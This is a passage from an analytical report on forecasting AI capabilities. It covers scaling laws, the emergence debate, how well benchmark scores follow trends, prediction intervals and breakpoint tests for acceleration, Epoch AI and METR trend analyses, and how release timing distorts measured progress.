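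More recent evidence comes from Delphi, a series of 88 training runs that all follow one recipe. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several forecasts of loss for Delphi's seven largest runs, the biggest of which used 333 times as much compute as any run available for fitting. The Delphi team's own forecast was off by 0.018 on average, while a Chinchilla-style formula fitted to the smaller runs was off by 0.149, about eight times as much. Long extrapolations of loss can therefore be very accurate when a team controls the recipe, but applying the standard formula is not enough.

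OpenAI also predicted a task score. HumanEval is a set of short Python programming problems, and the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that work. OpenAI went straight from compute to the pass rate with the formula

average of −log(pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

which it fitted to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It registered the predictions before training finished. It left out the 15 hardest problems, since pass rates near zero are very hard to estimate, and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published chart covers the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI reports that the others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

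Scores on other tasks were hard to predict. In Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had scored worse than smaller ones, so extrapolating would have predicted an even lower score for GPT-4, but GPT-4 reversed the decline. The report is good evidence that some scores can be predicted from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. It can't show how many, because OpenAI chose which forecasts to publish.

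### The emergence debate

A year earlier, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) had collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and argues that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted such abilities.

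On a test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Google's LaMDA models followed the same pattern but didn't improve sharply until 10^23. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 operations scored no better than chance, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute scored well above it.

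GPT-3 failed at every size on Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the architecture might be the cause, but Google's PaLM later passed with the same basic architecture and about eight times the compute.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a different explanation. Many of these tasks give credit only for a completely correct answer. If an answer has n parts and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p^n. For a task of 20 steps this gives:

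| Accuracy per step | Average number of steps right | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% |

The score rises gently from 80% to 99% with partial credit, but with all-or-nothing marking the same models go from almost always failing to usually succeeding.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the sudden improvement became smooth. When they kept the all-or-nothing marking but used many more test questions, the small models scored slightly above chance, which earlier tests had too few questions to detect. They also found that in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that supplied many of the claimed cases, more than 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under two ways of marking, exact match with the right answer and multiple choice.

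### What the metric explanation leaves out

This explains much of the evidence, but some sudden gains remain even when the scoring is gradual. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored MMLU and a similar Chinese exam using the probability the models assigned to the right option and the Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities. Both measures stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain level, then improved. Schaeffer and colleagues had found that switching to the Brier score removed the jumps in LaMDA's results, so whether gradual scoring removes a jump seems to depend on the task.

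The explanation also comes after the fact. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that the loss on six emergent tasks improved in small models while the scores stayed near chance, but they pointed out that this doesn't help predict when the scores will start to rise. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) explains that, for multiple-choice tests, part of the reason is that the score also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong answers. A model that gives the right option a probability of 30% is marked correct if the other 70% is spread evenly over three wrong options, but marked wrong if one of them has 35%. A forecast of the right answer's probability therefore isn't enough to predict the score.

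The p^n formula is limited because real steps are not independent. An agent may notice a mistake and fix it, or an early mistake may spoil everything after it. For many jobs, the all-or-nothing score is also the one that matters, since someone who needs all 20 steps done gets little from a model that reliably completes 18 of them. Raising the success rate per step from 0.95 to 0.99 is a smooth improvement, but it can make an unusable tool useful. An analyst can therefore accept Schaeffer and colleagues' account in full and still expect abrupt changes in what models are good for.

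### How often task scores follow a law

In the most quoted result, from *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), scores improved smoothly enough for a simple law to fit on 18 of 46 tasks, or 39%. Lourie, Hu and Cho plotted each task's score against the loss, using data from an earlier study that had trained and tested models of many sizes. On the other 28 tasks, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped late, were too noisy, or showed no trend.

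Small changes in the set-up could also change the pattern. Of the ten tasks that appeared in a second study, three looked clearly different there. Results on CommonsenseQA went up and down in the first study but followed a clean scaling law in the second. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in the first study but not in the second, because the second study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. On one reading-comprehension task, measuring the loss on computer code instead of web pages reversed which of two training datasets looked better.

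Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are much more optimistic. At Apple, they trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 popular benchmarks. They skip the loss altogether and fit

−log Q = A/C^α

where Q is the accuracy, corrected for guessing. They fitted the law to the smaller models and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by 2.0% on average, compared with 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-step method. Krajewski and colleagues think the two-step method does worse because errors in the predicted loss carry over into the predicted score. (A separate table in the same paper puts the direct law's average error at 4.7%, with misses of about 10% on school mathematics and 13% on one coding test.)

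The two results are compatible. Krajewski and colleagues used one training recipe, extrapolated by less than one order of magnitude, and fitted only models that scored at least 5 percentage points above chance. They found that each task becomes predictable only above some minimum amount of compute. When they retrained their models on ordinary web text without the added code and mathematics, scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance at every model size. So the law works best when a team keeps its data and methods fixed and the models can already partly do the task. It offers little help with tasks that current models cannot do at all, where forecasts matter most for spotting a discontinuity.

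Richer inputs can improve the forecasts. An average loss doesn't show which tokens the model has learned to predict, so *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network on the losses of individual tokens together with the model's accuracy so far. Its forecasts on 66 tasks were 44% better than those from the usual S-shaped curves. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) replaces the loss with signals specific to each task and tests them over an 18-fold increase in compute. Both methods need access to the model during training, which only the developer normally has.

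### Why outsiders can seldom run the test

To compare a new flagship model with a compute-based forecast, an analyst needs to know its training compute. OpenAI withheld this for GPT-4, along with the model's size and the make-up of its training data, and the charts in the technical report give compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Outsiders have to infer these figures. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, for example, estimates the size of OpenAI's models from how fast they produce text, extending an Epoch AI method that also uses prices. Such estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of three. With the value of k that Ho and colleagues estimated, an error of that size alone shifts the predicted capability by 0.18 units, or about four months of progress.

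Knowing a new model's training compute would not be enough to predict its scores, because developers also change their data. Lourie and colleagues note in *Small-Scale Experiments* that two models with the same loss have the same capabilities only if they trained on the same data. A curve that predicts scores from loss, fitted to one company's models, may therefore not work for another company's models or for the same company's next model.

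The laws above describe pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now follow it with large amounts of reinforcement learning, which has the model try tasks and strengthens whatever worked. Fortune (2025) describes how this teaches "reasoning models" to write out logical steps before they answer. Reinforcement learning has its own scaling laws. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits one to small training runs for AI agents, then uses it to plan a run on a larger model with four times the compute of the largest run in the fit. An agent trained by a rule borrowed from pre-training succeeded on 47.3% of the tasks, and the agent trained by the new law succeeded on 4 percentage points more. An outsider predicting a new model's performance would need to know how much compute went into each stage and have a separate curve for each.

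A model's score now also depends on how much compute it uses to answer. Krajewski and colleagues measured a simple version of this by letting models make several attempts at each programming problem. Success rose predictably with the number of attempts, and extra attempts helped larger models more. A formula using both training compute and the number of attempts predicted held-out results to within about 8%. Forecasters can therefore, in principle, account for the compute used to answer, but a single published score is hard to place on any curve when that amount is unknown.

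### GPT-4.5 as a test of scaling

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was the biggest model the public had been able to try, according to Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*. It relied on pre-training instead of the step-by-step reasoning that OpenAI had begun to sell in other models, so it seemed to be a clean test of whether more pre-training still improved models. OpenAI nevertheless wrote in the first version of its safety report that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model". It later removed that statement.

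According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the model was widely seen as disappointing and seemed to confirm reports from the previous autumn that scaling had stopped working. Lee (2025), in *OpenAI just released GPT-5—it just didn't call it that*, thought the model showed both the power and the limits of pre-trained models.

Others thought people had expected too much. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes that quotes OpenAI staff, reports the company's convention that each whole number in the GPT series stands for about 100 times as much compute. Half a number would then mean about ten times as much. The staff also said the loss had remained predictable, but called its connection to intelligence "amazing" and "mysterious". On this view, the forecast of loss from compute had held, and the disappointment was about the step from loss to intelligence.

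*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* argues that comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4 should account for better algorithms as well as more hardware. It assumes that developers get four times as much out of each unit of compute every year. Over the two years between the models, that is a factor of 16, so ten times the physical compute would amount to about 160 times the effective compute, which sets a higher bar for GPT-4.5.

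On the scale of Ho and colleagues, a rough estimate is that ten times the compute should add 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units, and two years of better algorithms at 0.3 units a year should add almost 0.6, for a total of about one unit. GPT-4.5 gained roughly half a unit over GPT-4, which is about the gain expected from the extra compute alone and well short of the total. This shortfall is weak evidence against scaling, because the tenfold figure is inferred only from a naming convention, and some of the algorithmic progress in those years came from teaching models to reason, which was not part of GPT-4.5's training.

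Most plausibly, pre-training still worked but had come to yield less improvement than reinforcement learning for the same compute. At the launch, OpenAI called the two complementary and said GPT-4.5 would be a stronger base for future reasoning models. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* cites evidence from open-source projects that reinforcement learning works much better on models that have had more pre-training. But OpenAI did not use a still bigger base for its next flagship, GPT-5. Epoch AI believes that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on the stages after pre-training. A forecast from total training compute alone would have placed GPT-5 below GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 came out about half a unit above it.

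## Fitting the earlier trend and testing for a break

Outsiders rarely know how much compute went into a new model, so most test it against the trend over release dates. They first have to decide which earlier models to include in the fit and how far from the trend line an ordinary new model could fall. Once several more models are out, they can also test whether the slope has changed.

### Choosing which models count

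Developers release many small, cheap models that aren't meant to be their best, so a line fitted to every release is a poor measure of the frontier. Analysts usually keep only the models that beat every earlier score. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses such a series and repeats its analysis on three others. The first contains the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The second gives the best score available on each day. The third also has a value for every day, but it rises in a straight line from each record to the next so that a burst of releases doesn't look like faster progress.

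A series of record scores leaves out models that set no record. On Epoch AI's index as of 1 September 2026, the record was still the 162.5 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had set on 9 June, although the trend line had since risen to 165. The series has no data point for those twelve weeks, so the fit doesn't reflect the shortfall. Lucky measurements are also more likely than unlucky ones to become records. An analyst judging how unusual a new flagship is should therefore also look at earlier flagships that fell short.

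The fit has to exclude the new model, because including it pulls the line towards that model's score. If nine models are released at even intervals and the ninth scores 6 points above the line fitted to the first eight, it is only 3.7 points above a line fitted to all nine.

### How far an ordinary release can land from the line

Suppose a developer has made eight evenly spaced releases, and their scores scatter around the fitted line with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the ninth release follows after the same interval, the analyst should allow a wider range around the predicted score than the common rule of thumb of two standard deviations, or ±3 points. The line is estimated from only eight noisy scores, so its height and slope could be slightly wrong.

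A 95% prediction interval allows for this. If the old trend continues, it should contain the new score 95% of the time. Its margin on each side of the line is

margin = t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − m)²/S)

where n is the number of earlier releases, s is the standard deviation of their residuals, x is the position of the new release, m is the average position of the earlier ones, and S is the sum of their squared distances from m. Under the root, the 1 represents the new model's own scatter, 1/n the uncertainty in the height of the line, and the last term the uncertainty in its slope, which grows with distance. The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution and is larger for short series, where s is itself a rough estimate.

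With releases at positions 1 to 8, m is 4.5 and S is 42. For position 9, the terms under the root are 1, 0.125 and 0.482, and the root of their sum is 1.27. With eight releases, t is 2.45, so the margin is 2.45 × 1.5 × 1.27, or about 4.7 points. If the line predicts 130, a model that follows the trend should score between about 125 and 135, so a score of 136 would stand out but 131 would not.

The same surplus of 6 would mean little in a shorter series with the same scatter:

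| Earlier releases | Steps ahead | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | ±10.2 |
| 8 | 1 | ±4.7 |
| 8 | 4 | ±5.8 |
| 16 | 1 | ±3.6 |

Claude Fable 5 makes a good real example. A line through the twelve records that reasoning models had set before it on Epoch AI's index predicts a score of 161.8 on its release date, with a 95% interval from 158.7 to 164.9. It scored 162.5, so it was almost exactly on trend. Epoch AI's own 90% interval for that date is wider, from 158.9 to 166.9, because it allows for errors in the index scores as well. Epoch AI refits the trend to 500 resampled versions of the index, adds the scatter around each line, and takes the middle 90% of the results. (Its line includes Claude Fable 5, so its interval is not a strict test of that model.)

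False alarms are unavoidable because one release in forty will land above the upper limit of a 95% interval even if the trend hasn't changed. Someone who tests twenty ordinary releases a year has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one apparent jump.

### Errors that the formula ignores

The formula assumes that each model's deviation from the trend is independent of the others. Successive models often share a base model, training data and testing methods, so they tend to deviate in the same direction. If the eight releases form four pairs, with the same error within each pair, the analyst has only four independent observations. The margin for the next release then grows from 4.7 points to nearly 10, so a surplus of 6 points falls within it.

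Repeated attempts at a task also provide overlapping information. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. If the attempts had been independent, a system should have succeeded every time or failed every time on about 60% of the tasks it tried, but the actual figure was 83%. Six attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of six tasks, and an analysis that treats them as equivalent will overstate how precisely the horizon is known.

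An ordinary line fit also gives every score the same weight, although some are far less certain than others. Older scores are less certain on Epoch AI's index, where the 90% range is more than 9 points wide for GPT-4 but about 2 points wide for GPT-5.1. For time horizons, the newer estimates are less certain. In data that Epoch AI took from METR, the upper limit is about four times the lower one for GPT-4 (2.5 to 9.7 minutes) and about eleven times for Claude Opus 4.5 (109 to 1,225 minutes).

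Errors at one end of a series can change the slope of the fitted trend. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a statistical mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or five to six weeks of progress at a doubling time of four months. That is small compared with the growth since 2019, but it affects the recent models used to judge whether progress has sped up. METR also reports that results depend more on modelling choices as models approach the limits of its tasks.

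### Testing for a change of slope

To test for an acceleration, an analyst fits a line that may bend once:

score = a + b × time + c × (time since the breakpoint, or 0 before it)

The slope is b before the breakpoint and b + c after it, so the slope ratio is (b + c)/b. The two segments must meet at the breakpoint, so a jump in the data will appear as a steeper slope. Fitting two separate lines allows both a jump and a change in slope.

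The test requires several releases after the break. Suppose the developer's scores rose by 2 points per release for the first eight models and then by 4, with the same scatter as before. If the analyst fits a separate line to each period, three releases after the break give a 95% margin of ±2.6 on the difference between the slopes, so a difference of 2 could be due to chance. A fourth release reduces the margin to ±1.6, which is enough to detect the change.

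Those margins are correct only if the analyst chose the breakpoint beforehand. Someone who tries every possible date and keeps the best fit will usually find a bend, because even a steady trend has stretches where several scores happen to rise quickly. Analysts therefore compare the bent line with a straight one on a measure that penalises extra parameters, usually the Akaike or Bayesian information criterion (AIC or BIC). A lower value is better on both.

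Epoch AI applied this method to 17 records on its index from December 2021 to December 2025. It tried 5,000 possible breakpoints, and 8 April 2024 fit best. Before that date, the frontier rose by 8.3 points a year. Afterwards it rose by 15.5 points a year, 1.85 times as fast. The bent line had an AIC of 43.6, against 48.8 for a straight line, and a BIC of 47.0 against 50.4. When Epoch AI resampled the records 2,000 times, the bent line had the lower AIC in 90% of the samples and the lower BIC in about 80%.

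This is fairly good evidence of an acceleration, but its size and date are uncertain. The 90% interval runs from 1.3 to 3.1 for the slope ratio and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the breakpoint. Epoch AI also didn't compare the bent line with a smooth curve that gets steadily steeper. It found a smaller acceleration (40%) in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024.

### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

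Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) filled that gap by testing which of eight curves best predicted later models on four measures of capability. The first two measures were Epoch AI's own index, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022, and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. The third was a mathematics index that Epoch AI built from models' answers to individual questions in several benchmarks, including FrontierMath. The fourth was a similar index for WeirdML V2, a newer version of the test of unusual machine-learning tasks.

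| Curve | What it assumes about progress |
|---|---|
| One straight line | A constant pace |
| Two separate lines | One pace for reasoning models and another for the rest, with a possible jump between them |
| Piecewise line | A constant pace, or one change of pace if BIC favours it |
| Line with a logarithmic term | A pace that grows slowly |
| Quadratic | A pace that grows by the same amount each year |
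| Power law | A pace that grows as a power of time |
| Exponential | A pace that grows by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | A pace that becomes infinite on a finite date |

The fits use the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line means the horizon in minutes grows exponentially, and the exponential curve means it grows much faster than exponentially.

A flexible curve can nearly always be made to fit existing data, so Epoch AI scored the curves on data not used to fit them. For its index, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024, predicted the later ones and measured the errors. It then added the next observation, refitted the curves and predicted again, repeating this to the end of the series. Epoch AI calculated errors over several periods but decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their predictions for the next six months. To test how stable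 the ranking was, it also dropped single observations or blocks of days and checked whether a different curve would have ranked first. It describes this check as approximate rather than a formal statistical test.

Three of the four measures (the index, the time horizon and the mathematics index) showed strong evidence of acceleration, and the two separate lines predicted best across all three. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. The main conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the series. But several of the curves that steepen over time also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI says it can't give a precise growth rate.

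On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fit best. This may be because the test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions. It may also be because the series includes only about a year of models from before the change, which makes a break hard to detect. The result is a reason to doubt that the acceleration was universal, but it is not good evidence of steady progress on this kind of task.

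Epoch AI limits the claim mainly to programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, and developers have tried to improve models' performance in them. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. The label "reasoning model" is also imprecise, since developers began using more reinforcement learning, more compute for each answer and written-out reasoning within the same few months. A curve fitted to dates can't separate the effects of these changes.

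### Why the estimates for 2024 differ

In a later analysis using index data from September 2026, Epoch AI found a trend of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. Ho and colleagues had also found a breakpoint in April 2024. On their own scale, the frontier rose by 0.352 units a year before the breakpoint and 0.689 after it.

| Analysis | Earlier pace per year | Later pace per year | Slope ratio | Division of the data |
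|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 0.352 units | 0.689 units | 1.95 | April 2024 |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | 8.3 points | 15.5 points | 1.85 | April 2024 |
| Epoch AI, data from September 2026 | 6 points | 14 points | about 2.3 | Model type |
| Epoch AI, time horizons | – | – | 1.4 | October 2024 |

Part of the difference between Epoch AI's two index estimates comes from where they start. The first begins in December 2021 and includes the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, a gain of about 7 points in a year. The second begins with GPT-4 in March 2023. The next record came almost a year later, with Claude 3 Opus, and was less than a point higher. The later start lowers the slope of the earlier trend because it leaves out the fast year and keeps the slow one.

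Dividing the models by type matters too, because a jump between the types can shift the breakpoint of a bent line. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Epoch AI's two lines are 4.7 points apart on that date, which is about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning pace. The bent line in the earlier analysis can't jump, so it can only approximate this gap by starting to rise steeply before the reasoning models arrive. Epoch AI's reasoning line shows the same effect when extended backwards. It meets the non-reasoning line in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model was on sale. The April 2024 breakpoint is therefore poor evidence that anything important happened that April.

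The same data show how a jump looks at the time. o1-mini scored 136.6, inside the 90% prediction interval for non-reasoning models, whose upper limit was then just under 138. Three months later the full o1 scored 142.7, well above an upper limit of about 139. The first model of the new kind would have passed as an ordinary release. (Some of the non-reasoning models on that line came out after o1-mini, so an analyst in September 2024 would have had a shorter series and a less certain interval.)

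The smaller figure for time horizons needn't conflict with the others, because it comes from different tasks and a scale whose steps may not match those of the index. The two index ratios, 1.85 and about 2.3, also fall well within Epoch AI's interval of 1.3 to 3.1. In all the analyses, measured progress sped up during or shortly before 2024, but they share many benchmarks, and Lewis suspects that a change in the mix of benchmarks produced part of the speedup.

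### How soon a test can detect an acceleration

Ho and colleagues tested their method on artificial data, where they knew whether progress had sped up. In a typical simulation, they created 600 models spread over ten years and 30 benchmarks of steadily rising difficulty. Capability rose in a straight line, with random noise, until the start of 2027 and then rose faster. They scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks. They then estimated capabilities from the scores alone, fitted a line with one bend to the frontier models, and reported an acceleration if the ratio of the slope after the bend to the slope before it passed a set threshold.

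The detection time of two to three months for a doubled pace assumes moderate noise and that all models speed up. Noise affected detection time the most. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. The method detected a fourfold increase in pace only slightly sooner than a doubling.

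The method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none (14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the period observed). If one period in five had a real acceleration and the method detected every one, 100 periods would produce 20 correct detections and about 30 false ones, so only about 40% of detections would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to pick out cases for further investigation. On the real data, their ratio was 1.95, just below the threshold of 2, so the method would not have flagged the best-known acceleration in the field.

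Two to three months is probably optimistic for a single developer. The simulation had about 60 models a year. A company that releases a flagship every six months would need a year and a half to release three new ones, and three were too few in the example above. Its smaller models can help only if their progress speeds up as well.

### Exponential, faster than exponential, or levelling off

A break test also depends on the curve the analyst assumes for growth without a break. If horizons have always grown faster than exponentially, their logarithms curve smoothly upward. A line with one bend will then fit better than a straight line and will place a breakpoint somewhere along the curve, even though the growth rate never changed suddenly.

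Recent horizons can't settle the question. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis from early 2026, fitted four shapes to METR's newer data. One was ordinary exponential growth, two could grow faster than that, and one levelled off. All four fitted about equally well, but they led to very different forecasts:

| Trend in ability | 50% horizon reaches one month | 50% horizon reaches 125 years |
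|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential horizon) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

Each date has a wide range around it. The straight line, for example, reaches one month between March 2028 and May 2029, and even that range is too narrow because the analysis treats the human task times as exact. A METR researcher replied that METR has data going back to 2019, and that most of the alternatives would probably fit the older models badly. When the reanalysis added those models, the four shapes still scored about the same. But the longer series had a visible kink that no single smooth curve fit well, as one would expect from a real break.

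Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that levelling off deserves as much attention as exponential growth. They took METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted a logistic curve, which grows fastest at its halfway point and then flattens towards a ceiling. Their best fit put the halfway point at 6 June 2025, so on this curve growth had already begun to slow. The average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

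That comparison heavily favours the logistic curve, as Ge and colleagues partly acknowledge. The logistic curve has more parameters than the exponential, and they scored both on the data used to fit them. They also fitted the logistic curve by minimising errors in minutes, while METR minimises errors in the logarithm of minutes. When errors are measured in minutes, the latest models almost entirely determine the fit. A 10% error for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon is 162 minutes, adds about 260 to the total squared error, while predicting a horizon of zero for GPT-4 adds only about 29.

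Later models also soon exceeded the ceiling implied by the simple logistic curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so an inflection between o3 in April 2025, with a horizon of 91 minutes, and GPT-5 that August, with 137 minutes, implies a ceiling of roughly three to four and a half hours. METR estimates horizons of almost five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and twelve hours for Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, the month the paper appeared.

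Ge and colleagues' second model, which is harder to dismiss, treats capability as the product of a base model and a reasoning component, each with its own logistic curve. The base component passes its inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning component in June 2026. They prove that a product of such curves grows exponentially at first, more slowly as each component levels off, and hardly at all once every component has levelled off. On this view, reasoning models kept growth exponential after base models had slowed, and the exponential growth will end unless there is another breakthrough. The argument assumes that the two components multiply, which Ge and colleagues call plausible but untested. They present the model as an alternative to METR's forecast rather than a refutation, although a later conference version has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing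 Exponentially*.

In its general reply to logistic fits, METR says on its website that it has seen no sign of exponential growth in horizons slowing down, and that the early part of a logistic curve looks just like an exponential. When a logistic curve is fitted to only that part, small changes in the data move the estimated ceiling enormously. This is a strong objection to any particular ceiling or inflection date, but it doesn't rule out a ceiling, since early data wouldn't reveal one.

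These disagreements matter less for testing the next release than for forecasting the next decade. Ge and colleagues' two-part model and METR's exponential gave similar predictions until about July 2026, so an analyst would have calculated much the same residual from either for any model released before then. A forecaster asking when horizons will reach a month has to choose between them.

The horizon scale may also create a bend in the trend. METR assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's figures put GPT-4 at 5 minutes in March 2023 and o1 at 39 minutes in December 2024, so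 the frontier crossed this easy stretch at about the time of the reported acceleration. If horizons are calculated from Nguyen and Fithian's curve, steady gains in ability would look like a temporary acceleration over that stretch.

This problem affects METR's published trend less than it might seem. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to the horizons from a straight-line fit like METR's. They suggest plotting ability instead when it is unclear what the horizon means. Using ability in a break test avoids the flat stretch, but the result is no longer in units of time.

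## Reading the dates of releases and the gaps between them

All of these fits place each model at its release date. Analysts use that date because it is public, but the developer chooses it, and by then has finished training and testing the model and may have used it internally for some time. If the delay between training and release varies from one model to the next, steady progress will look uneven.

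### How developers choose a release date

In *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟*, Sullivan quotes a Gartner analyst who says AI companies time releases to keep market share, win business customers or shape investors' expectations. OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to go public within the next year, which may also affect their release schedules.

Competitors' release dates also cluster. IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026) reports that in the first week of September 2026, Anthropic updated its Fable and Mythos models on Tuesday, Meta and Google released models on Wednesday, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on Thursday. Four research programmes are unlikely to have reached a milestone in the same three days by chance. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, partly attributed the recent pace to everyone returning from their summer holidays.

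Commercial pressure can affect a model's capability as well as its release date. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI could have put more compute into GPT-5 but probably chose not to, because market pressure left too little time for the extra training. A company that releases a model early for this reason adds a point to the trend that is earlier and lower than it would otherwise have been.

In other cases the public waits months for a model. OpenAI already had a far more capable model when it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, and it released GPT-4 the following March. Epoch AI's data dates the announcement of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to 20 December 2024 and its release to 16 April 2025. Wildeford recalls in *GPT-5* that the December results were well beyond what people had expected.

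Whether o3 counts as a jump depends on whether the analyst dates it by its announcement in December or its release in April. It scores 147.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models stood at 141.1 on the day of the announcement and 145.7 on the day of the release. By its release date, o3 is 1.4 points above the line, which is ordinary scatter. By its announcement date, it is 5.9 points above the line, or about five months of progress, and well above the 90% prediction interval's upper limit of 144.3 on that date. The comparison is rough because OpenAI may have changed the model between the two dates, and the line uses release dates for every model.

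### Steady progress, uneven steps

Suppose a developer's best model improves by a steady 15 points a year. If the developer releases a model every two months, each scores 2.5 points more than the last. If it releases one every four months, the gain is 5 points, and if it releases one a year, the gain is 15. Users would probably call the yearly model a leap and the more frequent 2.5-point releases minor updates, although the models improve at the same rate.

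Now suppose the developer finishes a model every six months, and the first four score 100, 107.5, 115 and 122.5. It releases each model as soon as it is finished, except the third, which it holds for three months. The trend rises 3.75 points during the wait, so the third model is 3.75 points below the trend when it is released. The fourth model comes out on schedule, three months after the third, and scores 7.5 points higher. Anyone who computes the pace from those two releases gets 30 points a year, twice the true pace of 15.

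The steps on the real index are just as uneven. The full o1 came 96 days after o1-mini and raised the record by 6.0 points, while GPT-5 Pro came 61 days after GPT-5 and raised it by 0.3. Epoch AI fits a single straight line to the series that includes both steps.

A constant delay between training and release shifts the trend line later without changing its slope. A shrinking delay makes the slope steeper, because the public sees more than a year of training progress each year. Obsolete suggests this happened after GPT-4, when competition led developers to release models almost as soon as they had trained them. If the delay fell from six months to nothing over two years, the models released in those years would cover 30 months of progress, and a true pace of 15 points a year would appear as 18.75, a slope ratio of 1.25. To produce the near-doubling reported for 2024, the delay would have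 had to fall by about two years over the same period, but the known delays for GPT-4 and o3 were only months. Shorter delays may have contributed to the measured acceleration, but they can't explain most of it.

### One strong model or a hundred small upgrades

Lewis imagines that every other developer gives up and Anthropic has one much stronger model, which he calls Claude Cthulhu. Anthropic could release it on 1 January 2027, after about six months with no new record, or it could spend those months releasing a hundred small upgrades that lead up to it. The best public model on 1 January is the same either way, but someone who plots models by rank would see a slowdown in the first case and an unprecedented burst of progress in the second.

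A numerical example can show which measures remain valid. Suppose Anthropic's models had gained 15 points a year for three years, with a release every six months, and then gained 15 points in the last six months.

| Measure | One release | A hundred upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| New records in the half-year | 1 | 100 |
| Average time between records | 6 months | under 2 days |
| Largest single step | 15 points | 0.15 points |
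| Slope of one line through all releases | 16.3 points a year | 17.6 points a year |
| Gain over the half-year | 15 points | 15 points |

Rank, the number of records, the time between records and the size of the largest step depend almost entirely on how Anthropic divides its progress into releases, so an analyst can't use any of them to measure pace. The fitted slope depends on this much less. The hundred upgrades all fall in the last six months and pull the line towards the faster pace of that period, but if that pace had matched the earlier one, the slope would have been 15 in both cases. The total gain between two fixed dates doesn't change at all, provided the strong model is out by the second date.

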